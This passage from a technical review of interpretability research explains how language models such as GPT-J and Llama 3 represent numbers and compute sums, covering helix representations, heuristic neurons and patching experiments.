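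They compared the helix with four alternatives. One was the real vector for 47, which sets the standard for the others. The second kept only the nine directions that PCA ranks highest. The third used the circles without the line, and the fourth was a polynomial, built from a, a² and so on up to a⁹. They then repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer:

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Real vector |
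|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86 percent of the real vector's effect, compared with 74 percent for PCA. PCA is a demanding comparison because it picks the directions that capture the most variation in the vectors, whether or not that variation matters for addition. The helix captures more of the information that matters for addition, even though it captures less variation overall.

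The line contributes surprisingly little, since the circles alone reach 82 percent. But the line's fitted direction overlaps with one of the directions for the period-100 circle, so removing the line from the formula doesn't remove all the information about size.

The helix does worse than PCA on three tasks: division, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The last task only requires the model to repeat a, but even there the helix misses something that PCA captures. GPT-J's representation of a number evidently contains more than a line and four circles, although addition may not need the rest.

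Further checks support the result for addition. When the researchers fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched with the other 20 percent, it still beat PCA, so the fit was not just memorisation of the vectors. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that 47 was labelled as, say, 12, patching with the result had no meaningful effect. It would have had one if the formula were flexible enough to fit anything. The helix also worked for the second number in the sum.

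These tests show that the helix is largely sufficient to restore the right answer. To test whether it is also necessary, Kantamneni and Tegmark removed only the helix directions from the residual stream. This did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

### The same waves in other models

The patching results for the input numbers also held in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, the helix and the circles outperformed the alternatives at most of the formula sizes tested.

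Other researchers have found similar waves in more models, though mostly with probes rather than causal tests. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built probes to read a number's value from its embedding in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, then tested them on numbers the probes had not seen. A probe based on waves was nearly always highly accurate and did much better than one that assumed the numbers lay on a line.

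The probe misread four numbers in a 1-billion-parameter Llama: 0, 4, 977 and 999. In a small causal test, the researchers adjusted those numbers' embeddings to fit the wave pattern better, and the model's error rate on sums involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent.

Their one exception was the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05 percent of sums wrong, with numbers up to 499. A model can therefore add very well without clear waves in its embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may still build a helix later in the network, since the helix in GPT-J works much better after the first layer than in the embeddings. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of six models. Their wave-based probes were more than 80 percent accurate almost everywhere except in the first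 and last layers. But they left out models above 30 billion parameters, so it remains open whether OLMo 2 32B forms waves after its embeddings.

### GPT-J layer by layer

A helix for each input number is only the starting point of the Clock algorithm. GPT-J also has to bring the two helices together and produce one for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this in four steps, with the model's 28 layers numbered from 0 to 27:

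1. GPT-J represents 47 and 38 as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the "=" position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for 85.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the token 85.

The best evidence that the sum is represented as a helix comes from the "=" position. The researchers replaced the vector there with one calculated from a + b alone, using the same nine-value formula. At some layers, this restored the right answer better than a PCA version with 27 directions.

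For the second step, they patched attention heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect. GPT-J has 448 heads, and the top 20 accounted for 83.9 percent of the effect of all of them together. The researchers sorted these 20 into three groups:

| Group | Heads | Main layers | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input heads | 11 | 9–14 | copy the helices of the two numbers to "=" |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | pass on the helices of the two numbers and of the sum |
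| Output heads | 5 | 24–26 | pass the helix of the sum to the output scores |

To check the grouping, they replaced each head's real output with the helices its group should produce, and allowed the output heads to affect only the final scores. This preserved almost 80 percent of the 20 heads' combined effect. Only the four mixed heads could help compute the sum, so the MLPs must do most of the computation.

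Mamidanna and colleagues found similar timing with a different method. They blocked tokens from exchanging information about specific numbers in the early layers, let the last token attend to the others for a limited number of layers, and then cut it off again. In GPT-J, they chose layers 9 to 16 for the middle step. With only this window, GPT-J still solved 64.7 percent of the sums it could solve normally. These layers fit the input heads well, but about a third of the sums failed, so the window leaves out something that GPT-J uses.

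In Llama 3.1 8B, a window of two layers, 15 and 16, preserved 77.1 percent of the correct sums. Llama seems to move the numbers in one short step, while GPT-J spreads this work over several layers. Both models copy the numbers first and then do most of the calculation at the last token.

For the third and fourth steps, Kantamneni and Tegmark separated two ways an MLP can influence the answer. It can raise the score of 85 directly, or it can change the residual stream in a way that later layers use. MLPs 14 to 18 work mostly in the second way, and the helix of the sum describes their output better with each layer. From layer 19 on, the helix describes the output less well and the direct effect grows. We would expect this if the earlier MLPs build the sum and the later ones convert it into token scores. Some MLPs in these ranges matter little. Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95 percent of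 the total effect, and MLPs 15, 24 and 25 are not among them.

### Inside the MLPs

The same division shows up in individual neurons. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each MLP, too many to patch one by one, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient (how much the answer would change if the neuron's output changed slightly). They kept the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1 percent of those in all the MLPs, and fixed the rest at their average outputs. GPT-J still solved 80 percent of the sums.

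They then looked at what goes into each of these neurons. If the values in the residual stream form helices, a neuron's weighted sum of them should be a combination of straight lines and waves. For each neuron, they therefore fitted the formula

N(a, b) = sum over t = a, b and a + b of [ c × t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 of k × cos(2π(t − d)/T) ]

The constants c, k and d set the slope of each line and the size and shift of each wave. They differ from term to term, so each neuron has 27 constants, which are enough to predict its input for all 10,000 sums. For example, if a neuron had one large wave with T = 10 and t = a + b, its input would peak whenever the sum ends in a certain digit.

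When the researchers replaced the real values with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values for the same neurons. The formula fitted the more important neurons better. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mainly on the waves in a and b, and those in later layers mainly on the waves in a + b.

This experiment connects the representation to the calculation more closely than the results for whole MLPs do. But the missing quarter could be noise that the formula smooths over or part of some other method. The choice of measure also matters, because switching off some neurons raised the right answer's average score without making GPT-J more accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the score rose a lot for some sums and hardly at all for others, so they used accuracy to select the neurons. Their comparison of the helix with PCA uses average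 scores, so it does not directly show how many answers each would get right.

### Why not add along the line?

GPT-J represents the numbers 0 to 99 in order along a line. Adding along this line would be much simpler than adding angles, so it is not obvious why the model also needs circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the line is not precise enough. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations after the first layer. It had an R² of 0.997, so it accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation. They then added pairs of numbers along this line and took the number nearest to the result. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

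For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number's position. Addition needs an exact answer, and an error of more than about half a unit makes the answer wrong. Adding two numbers combines their errors, so a sum of 85 could easily come out as 83 or 87.

Circles make the calculation more tolerant of such errors. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so the last digit can still be identified despite a small error in the angle. A rough estimate from the line or the largest circle is then enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

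They call this a conjecture, and their test of it is preliminary. The test shows that the line GPT-J has after its first layer is too imprecise for reliable addition, but it does not rule out that training could have produced a more precise one.

### Errors of ten

In many of the sums that GPT-J gets wrong, it doesn't output a number. When the wrong answer is a number, it is 10 too low 45.7 percent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 percent of the time.

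Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Forgetting to carry would make such answers more common. In 47 + 38, for example, the last digits add up to 15, and forgetting to carry the one gives 75 instead of 85. The finding counts against column addition as an explanation for GPT-J's mistakes. Error patterns alone could not rule out that explanation for the closed models that Zhou and colleagues examined.

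The final step, from helix to token, offers a better explanation. The most influential late neurons raise and lower the scores of answers at regular intervals, often with the same period as the wave they respond to. Across all the sums, the strongest wave in GPT-J's final scores usually has a period of 10, so 75 and 95 get high scores along with 85, much as 75 came close to 85 in the simplified calculation above. Any inaccuracy in the model's estimate of the answer's size can then lead it to choose 75 or 95 instead.

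The scores also tend to slope downwards, which favours smaller answers. This would explain why GPT-J is more often 10 too low than 10 too high, and why it does worse with large numbers.

Many of the late neurons also produce a wave with a period of 200, which the helix formula does not include. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this wave separates answers below 100 from those above. A wave of that length would distinguish 85 from 185, which the four circles cannot do.

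### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helices of 47 and 38 go into MLPs 14 to 18 and that the helix of 85 comes out. The largest gap in their account is how the MLPs produce that helix. They suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities behind the toy network's Clock algorithm, but could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that those identities require.

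A plain MLP has no direct way to multiply two values, so GPT-J would have to approximate the products needed to add angles, or avoid them as the Pizza algorithm does. Many neurons, each covering a few combinations of remainders, might also produce the right position on each circle. There is strong evidence that GPT-J represents the numbers and their sum as helices, but weaker evidence that it computes the sum by anything like adding angles.

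The evidence is even weaker for Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, because the researchers did not trace the heads, MLPs and neurons of either model as they did for GPT-J. They infer from the helix of the sum at the last token that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

### The weaker fit in Llama 3.1 8B

That inference is least secure for Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The helix describes Llama's input numbers well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix of the sum fits considerably worse at the last token than it does in the other two models. They think Llama probably uses a modified or additional algorithm and tentatively attribute this to its gated MLPs, but they did not investigate further. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the closely related Llama 3 8B with firing patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

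Gated neurons can multiply directly, which should make the trigonometric identities in the Clock algorithm easier to compute. Gating alone is therefore not an obvious reason for a model to use a different algorithm.

The weak fit might also come partly from the formula. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that the same model represents sums on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has no circles with periods of 20 or 50, so it would miss part of Llama's representation of the sum even if Llama were adding on circles throughout.

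The comparison therefore only partly supports extending the account of the two older models to Llama. Llama has the same kind of input features, but the helix tests don't establish whether it combines them in the same way. They also can't show the effect of size, since the three models are about equally large. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that models of other sizes may add differently. They also note that models that split numbers into digits, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, must need extra steps, because they have to combine a 4 and a 7 into 47 before they can treat it as one number.

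## Heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B

The helix of the sum fits Llama 3.1 8B poorly at the last token, so that model may add in some other way. Nikankin and colleagues describe a possible alternative in the closely related Llama 3 8B. In their account, the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", made up of many heuristic neurons, rather than a single procedure. Each neuron raises the scores of all the answers that fit some simple pattern, and the right answer ends up with the highest score because these increases add up. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

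### A circuit with few attention heads

Each problem, such as "226 − 68 =", had four tokens. The problems covered the four basic operations, with numbers from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token. The researchers gave no instructions or worked examples, because the circuit might then include components that only process that extra text. They searched for the circuit using only problems the model answers correctly.

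To find the circuit, they patched one attention head or MLP at a time with its output from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model moved from the first answer, r = 158, towards the second, r′ = 38:

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

P is an answer's probability before the swap, and P\* is its probability afterwards. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the second fraction is 2. If the probability of 38 also doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the first fraction is 1, and the effect is 1.5. This measure gives a lot of weight to small changes in the probabilities of unlikely answers, but the same components ranked highest when the researchers used logits instead.

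Most of the MLPs turned out to matter, but very few of the heads did. A single circuit with the heads for all four operations has an average faithfulness of 0.96. With only the heads that each operation needs, the figures are:

| Operation | Attention heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 |

The same three attention heads serve all four operations. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the "=" position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Performance did not change when the researchers blocked earlier heads from moving information to the positions these three copy from. Each head therefore copies information about only one token, and "=" is the first position with information about both numbers. The two heads that copy the numbers are in the two-layer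 window that Mamidanna and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

The first MLP computes features of the numbers before the heads copy them. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. Later neurons can use these features.

Nikankin and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the answer at every layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the "=" position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Since the circuit in those layers is almost entirely MLPs, the MLPs must be writing the answer.

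### About 200 neurons per layer

The researchers then patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time and ranked them by effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer and fixing the others at their average values preserved most of the model's performance, although 200 neurons are only about 1.5 percent of a layer. The total over the 16 layers is 3,200 neurons for each operation. The first half of the network kept all its neurons, so this small number applies only to the later layers, where the answer appears.

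The four operations use partly different neurons. On average, two operations share 54 percent of the neurons that either one uses, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

An even smaller set is necessary for addition. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, zeroed the 320 most important neurons across layers 16 to 31 of Llama 3 8B. The model's accuracy on sums up to 999 fell from 92.0 to 0.3 percent, whereas zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 percent.

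### What the neurons respond to

To find out what each neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly it fires for every pair of numbers. They also checked which number tokens its output vector raises most. From these plots they defined five types of heuristic:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an input number or the answer is in a certain interval | layer 24, neuron 12439: answers from 150 to 180 |
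| Remainder | an input number or the answer has a certain remainder | layer 29, neuron 1647: answers divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | an input number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | layer 31, neuron 2919: answers ending in 64 |
| Identical operands | the two input numbers are equal | layer 30, neuron 8806: raises the score of 0 in subtraction |
| Multi-result | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | layer 24, neuron 9306: 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

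Neuron 1647 fires for answers divisible by 8, and the ten number tokens it raises most, including 192, 384 and 288, are also all divisible by 8. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic.

Neurons that respond to only one of the input numbers are often indirect heuristics, which probably pass information to later neurons rather than supporting particular answers. For example, neuron 360 in layer 16 fires in subtraction problems when the second number ends in 8, but the tokens it raises most include 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with that pattern.

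The researchers automated the labelling because there were too many neurons to sort by hand. To test whether a neuron supports answers ending in 8, for example, they listed all the problems with such an answer. They then listed the same number of problems, choosing those in which the neuron added most to the score of the right answer. The neuron got the label if the two lists shared at least 60 percent of their problems. For indirect heuristics, they considered only how strongly the neuron fired. A neuron could receive several labels.

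This procedure labelled 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. But the 60 percent threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. About half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron with an unrelated pattern would match that heuristic about 50 percent of the time. It would match the heuristic for answers divisible by 13 only about 8 percent of the time. The researchers also compared each neuron with a long list of possible patterns, and chose the threshold by estimating by eye how many labels were false. Some of the individual labels may therefore be wrong, but the 91 percent is still good evidence that most of these neurons have a recognisable pattern.

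The result also depends on the list of heuristics. Du and colleagues used the same threshold with a much narrower set, in which each heuristic specified one digit of the answer, and only 66 of their 320 neurons matched. Their set left out ranges, most remainders and everything about the input numbers, so this doesn't contradict the 91 percent. They then trained a simple classifier on the activity of all 320 neurons together, and it identified the answer's digits with more than 90 percent accuracy. Many neurons evidently carry some information about a digit without responding cleanly to that digit alone.

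### From 226 − 68 to 158

Nikankin and colleagues use 226 − 68 as their main example. After the attention heads have brought the two numbers and the minus sign to the "=" position, these three neurons are among those that fire:

- Neuron 4942 in layer 17 fires when the second number leaves a remainder of 5 to 25 after division by 50. For 68, the remainder is 18. This is an indirect heuristic.
- Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires because the answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
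- Neuron 1582 in layer 30 fires because the answer ends in 8, and raises the scores of numbers ending in 8.

The last two neurons together favour 158, 168 and 178 equally, so the model needs others to choose between them. Suppose a further neuron supported answers with a 5 in the tens place, and each of the three direct heuristics added one point:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
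|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 gets all three points, although each neuron also supports other answers. In the real model, far more neurons contribute, and by different amounts. Many of them also fire for some of the wrong problems or fail to fire for some of the right ones.

The example does not show how the neurons detect their patterns. A neuron could detect that the answer is between 150 and 180 from the approximate sizes of the two numbers. Detecting that the answer ends in 8 requires information about both last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues do not trace the source of that information. Circles of period 10 could supply it, so evidence for heuristic neurons is not in itself evidence against a helix. Neuron 1582 is in layer 30, well after the layer where the probes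 can first read the answer, so it may be reinforcing a result that earlier layers produced.

### Knocking out the neurons

Two experiments tested whether the heuristics affect the answers as their labels predict. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons with a particular label, such as "the first number is even". They then gave the model 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it normally gets right. They repeated this for every heuristic, with these average accuracies:

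| Operation | Problems that fit the heuristic | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The damage is greater on problems that fit the heuristic, especially in addition. In multiplication, the difference is only 9 percentage points. The model also fails on some problems that don't fit the heuristic, so the neurons do more than their labels describe.

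Even with a heuristic's neurons removed, the model usually still solves problems that fit the heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't fire on many of the problems they should, so removing them makes no difference on those problems. Each problem also fits several heuristics, and the others can still provide enough support for the right answer.

The second experiment addressed this overlap by removing several heuristics at once. For each problem, the researchers listed the heuristics that fit its numbers and its answer, and switched off the neurons that matched them best, up to about 80 per layer in Llama 3 8B. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose heuristics did not fit the problem. Switching off the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more.

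This is strong evidence that the labels identify neurons the model needs for a particular problem, but weaker evidence that the neurons implement independent rules. The list for 226 − 68 includes neurons that raise the score of 158, so removing them should lower accuracy under any account in which late neurons write the answer. They could all be using the result of a shared calculation earlier in the network.

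### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B still gets about 3 percent of the additions wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether too few heuristics fit these problems, or whether the ones that fit give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 problems the model gets right with 50 it gets wrong.

On average, more heuristic neurons fit the problems the model got wrong than those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain the wrong answers. The researchers then totalled how much these neurons raised the score of the right answer, based on how strongly each one fired and how much its output favoured the answer's token. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right.

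The evidence therefore points to weak support for the right token, but the difference is small and the sample is only 100 problems. The total also excludes support for wrong answers. A model can fail with normal support for 158 if 168 receives even more, and this analysis would not detect that.

### Symbols, words and code

All these experiments used bare symbols, so the same neurons might not matter for other kinds of prompt. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving Llama 3 8B the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the 200 most important neurons in each layer for each format. For addition, 784 neurons were in the top 200 of their layer for all three formats.

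The shared neurons matter in every format. When the researchers kept only these neurons in the later MLPs, the model added and subtracted almost as well as it did with all its neurons, provided that the shared set came from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact in both tests, so different formats could still use different components to find the numbers and the operation.

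For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues also copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the addition and subtraction failures they tested, all of which were on problems written as symbols. They conclude that the failures come from how strongly the shared neurons fire rather than from a separate circuit. However, late neurons in the successful run may already carry the right answer, so copying their activity could correct the output whatever had caused the original failure.

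The neurons' labels are less stable than their importance. Among the shared addition neurons, 53.9 percent had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The average over the four operations was 30.6 percent. Requiring an exact match is strict because a neuron can have several labels, and the sets usually overlapped considerably. Still, a neuron's label probably describes its behaviour in one kind of prompt better than it describes a fixed rule.

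### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Nikankin and colleagues measured the accuracy of all four models on bare problems with numbers from 0 to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Llama 3 70B is no more accurate at addition than Llama 3 8B. The older models do far worse here than in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used smaller numbers and included an instruction to output a number.

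Division is a poor measure of skill here. Only the whole-number part of the result counts, so 45 ÷ 4 should give 11. Half of the problems therefore have the answer 0, which helps the weaker models but doesn't explain why the 70B model falls to 73 percent, below Pythia. The prompt doesn't tell the model to round down, so the larger model may sometimes be answering a slightly different question.

The rise in multiplication accuracy from 84 to 99 percent appears to be the clearest benefit of size, though the prompt may also affect it. Naganna and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 2,520 multiplications with answers up to 999. It solved 75.4 percent when they wrote the problems as symbols and 96.9 percent when they wrote them as code. The smaller model can evidently multiply better than its score on symbols suggests.

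The two Llama models look similar internally. In both, a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and a small share of the neurons in the later MLPs does most of the remaining computation. Probes can first decode the answer about halfway through each network, at layer 16 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 39 of 80 in the 70B model. The 70B model has many more layers before and after that point, but nobody has established what the additional layers do for a simple sum.

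This proportion does not hold for smaller Llamas. Naganna and colleagues found that a probe first reads more than half of the answers correctly at layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 18 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 14 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. The smallest model therefore has few layers left to refine an answer. The shared neurons still mattered in the 3B and 1B models, but Meta built both partly by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so they may have inherited its neurons rather than learned similar ones separately.

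The prompt-specific knockout also worked in the 70B model, and Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the effect holds across model sizes. The effect was stronger in both Llamas than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The researchers hypothesize that this reflects a "more sophisticated development" of the bag of heuristics in the 70B model, perhaps because of its size and modern training. But the 8B model is close in size to the two older models and also shows the stronger effect, so training, tokens or gated MLPs could explain the difference without scale.

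Neuron counts also don't establish that the 70B model has a larger bag of heuristics. The researchers switched off up to about 160 neurons per layer in that model, compared with 80 in the 8B model, but they chose these limits for the experiment. Du and colleagues likewise chose to study 640 neurons in the 70B model and 320 in the 8B model. Naganna and colleagues counted more shared addition neurons in larger models (332 in the 1B model, 661 in the 3B model and 784 in the 8B model), but they selected a fixed number per layer, and the larger models have more layers. They did not test the 70B model.

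Two other experiments compared how well researchers can control the answers of the two Llamas. Du and colleagues tried to change the last digit of a sum, for example from 6 to 7. They switched off the neurons most important for a final 6 and set those for a final 7 to their usual level when the answer ends in 7. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should become 573. The interventions produced the intended answer this often:

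| Intervention on addition | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit (Du and colleagues) | 81.4% | 42.3% |
| Units (Baeumel and colleagues) | 51% | 24% |
| Tens (Baeumel and colleagues) | 33% | 15% |
| Hundreds (Baeumel and colleagues) | 68.5% | 33.5% |

Both models have groups of neurons that affect particular digits, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons belong to these groups. For instance, a neuron that fires for answers from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. However, the groups are much larger than the sets in the other studies, and in the 8B model each one contains about 60 percent of a layer's neurons on average. Baeumel and colleagues obtained their figures in the table only from sums without carrying. When they made a swap in the 8B model that should have carried a one, the next digit usually stayed the same, so the model must handle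 carrying at least partly elsewhere.

Control is about half as effective in the 70B model in all four rows. The larger model may spread the computation over more neurons, so that the unaltered ones can preserve the original answer. The selection methods, which both teams developed mainly on the 8B model, may also miss more of the relevant neurons in the 70B model. Control does not weaken steadily as models grow, because Du and colleagues achieved only 49.4 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. To find out whether the bag of heuristics grows with model size, researchers would have to measure how many neurons each model needs to reach the same faithfulness, and then label those neurons in the same way.

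## A shared addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix of the sum fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J, but they did not trace how Llama adds. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, starting from questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

A model could answer this in two ways. It could represent the twelve months as points 30° apart on a circle and move six steps from August to February, much as the toy network added mod 113. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

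*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles of weekdays and months in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which made it natural to guess that models add by turning along the circle. But the paper also found these circles in GPT-2, which has no real ability to answer questions that require adding days or months, so having a circle is not enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

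Llama's mistakes also count against turning. Feucht and colleagues asked about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, adding up to two full cycles (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours):

| Questions about | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

"Three months after June" stays within the year (6 + 3 = 9), while "three months after November" goes past December (11 + 3 = 14). On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so both questions should be equally easy. Questions that go past December also tend to add larger numbers, which could explain part of the gap in accuracy. But among questions that add 12 months or fewer, all the errors are still on those that go past December.

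### Searching for a subspace

To find where Llama combines August and six, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The vector at the last token has 4,096 values, and information about the month and the number of months may be spread across many of them. Patching the whole vector would change both, so the method searches for a subspace, a small set of directions within the vector, that carries information about only one of the two.

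The researchers run the model on an original prompt and on a second prompt, and swap only the part of the vector that lies in the subspace:

new vector = original vector − its part in the subspace + the second vector's part in the subspace

A training procedure adjusts the directions, but not the model, until the swap changes the answer as intended. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April, and the second asks for six months after October. The expected answers are:

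| What the subspace should carry | Question after the swap | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | two months after October | December |
| Number of months | six months after April | October |
| Answer | six months after October | April |

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer. Feucht and colleagues measured it on 512 pairs of prompts per task that they had not used to train the subspace. The best subspaces had between 8 and 16 directions. Around the MLP in layer 18, the results were:

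| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Number added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For the three calendar and clock tasks, the inputs are separate before the layer 18 MLP, and the answer is available after it. The accuracy for the starting month also drops by about 80 percentage points after this MLP, which therefore seems to do much of the combining. For plain sums, the answer also appears here, but the two numbers are harder to separate beforehand.

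The circle of months or weekdays is missing from this step. Probes find it at the token for the starting month or day throughout the network, but they don't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Other evidence suggests that the weekday circle does not work like a dial. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's representation of a weekday smoothly around the circle at layer 2, and the model's output changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly between them.

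High interchange accuracy doesn't prove that the model normally uses the directions found, because the search selects whatever directions change the answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which swapping a subspace changed a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway. The table also doesn't show whether the "answer" at layer 18 is the number 14 or the month February.

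### From 14 to February

Swaps between tasks test both points. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on a single task, so the subspaces were not fitted to these swaps. They combined the answer subspaces for plain sums and for months, then patched from a prompt such as "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months. If layer 18 represents the answer as a number, later layers should convert the 14 into February.

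Patching usually produced the expected answer for months, with accuracy close to Llama's normal accuracy on such questions. Patching at layer 18 produced the expected month, day or hour at least 40 percent of the time on all three tasks.

The researchers then patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum. The model answered 14, and never a month. Questions with the same final answer gave different numbers. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September, but patching them gave 9 and 21. So at layer 18, the model has not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12.

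This swap produced either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high in more than 60 percent of cases. For example, with "six months after August," the swap raised the probability of both 14 and 114. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent hundreds when it answers questions about months, so the patched vector doesn't rule out 114.

The same experiment helps explain Llama's mistakes. Llama gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but patching from that question into a plain sum can produce 30, the correct total. Among the months questions Llama answered wrongly, 63 percent of the patches produced the correct sum. This is close to the success rate for months questions in general, so the sum seems to be present about as often when the final answer is wrong. Many of the mistakes must therefore occur when Llama converts the number to a month. Feucht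 and colleagues did not study how later layers do this.

### Steering with probes from plain sums

To see how the model represents 14, the researchers trained linear probes on plain sums. For each period from 1 to 150, one probe predicted the cosine of the sum's angle and another predicted the sine. They could reliably recover only periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) had already reported a circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The new result is that the same probes also show circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 when Llama answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, whose cycles are 12, 7 and 24.

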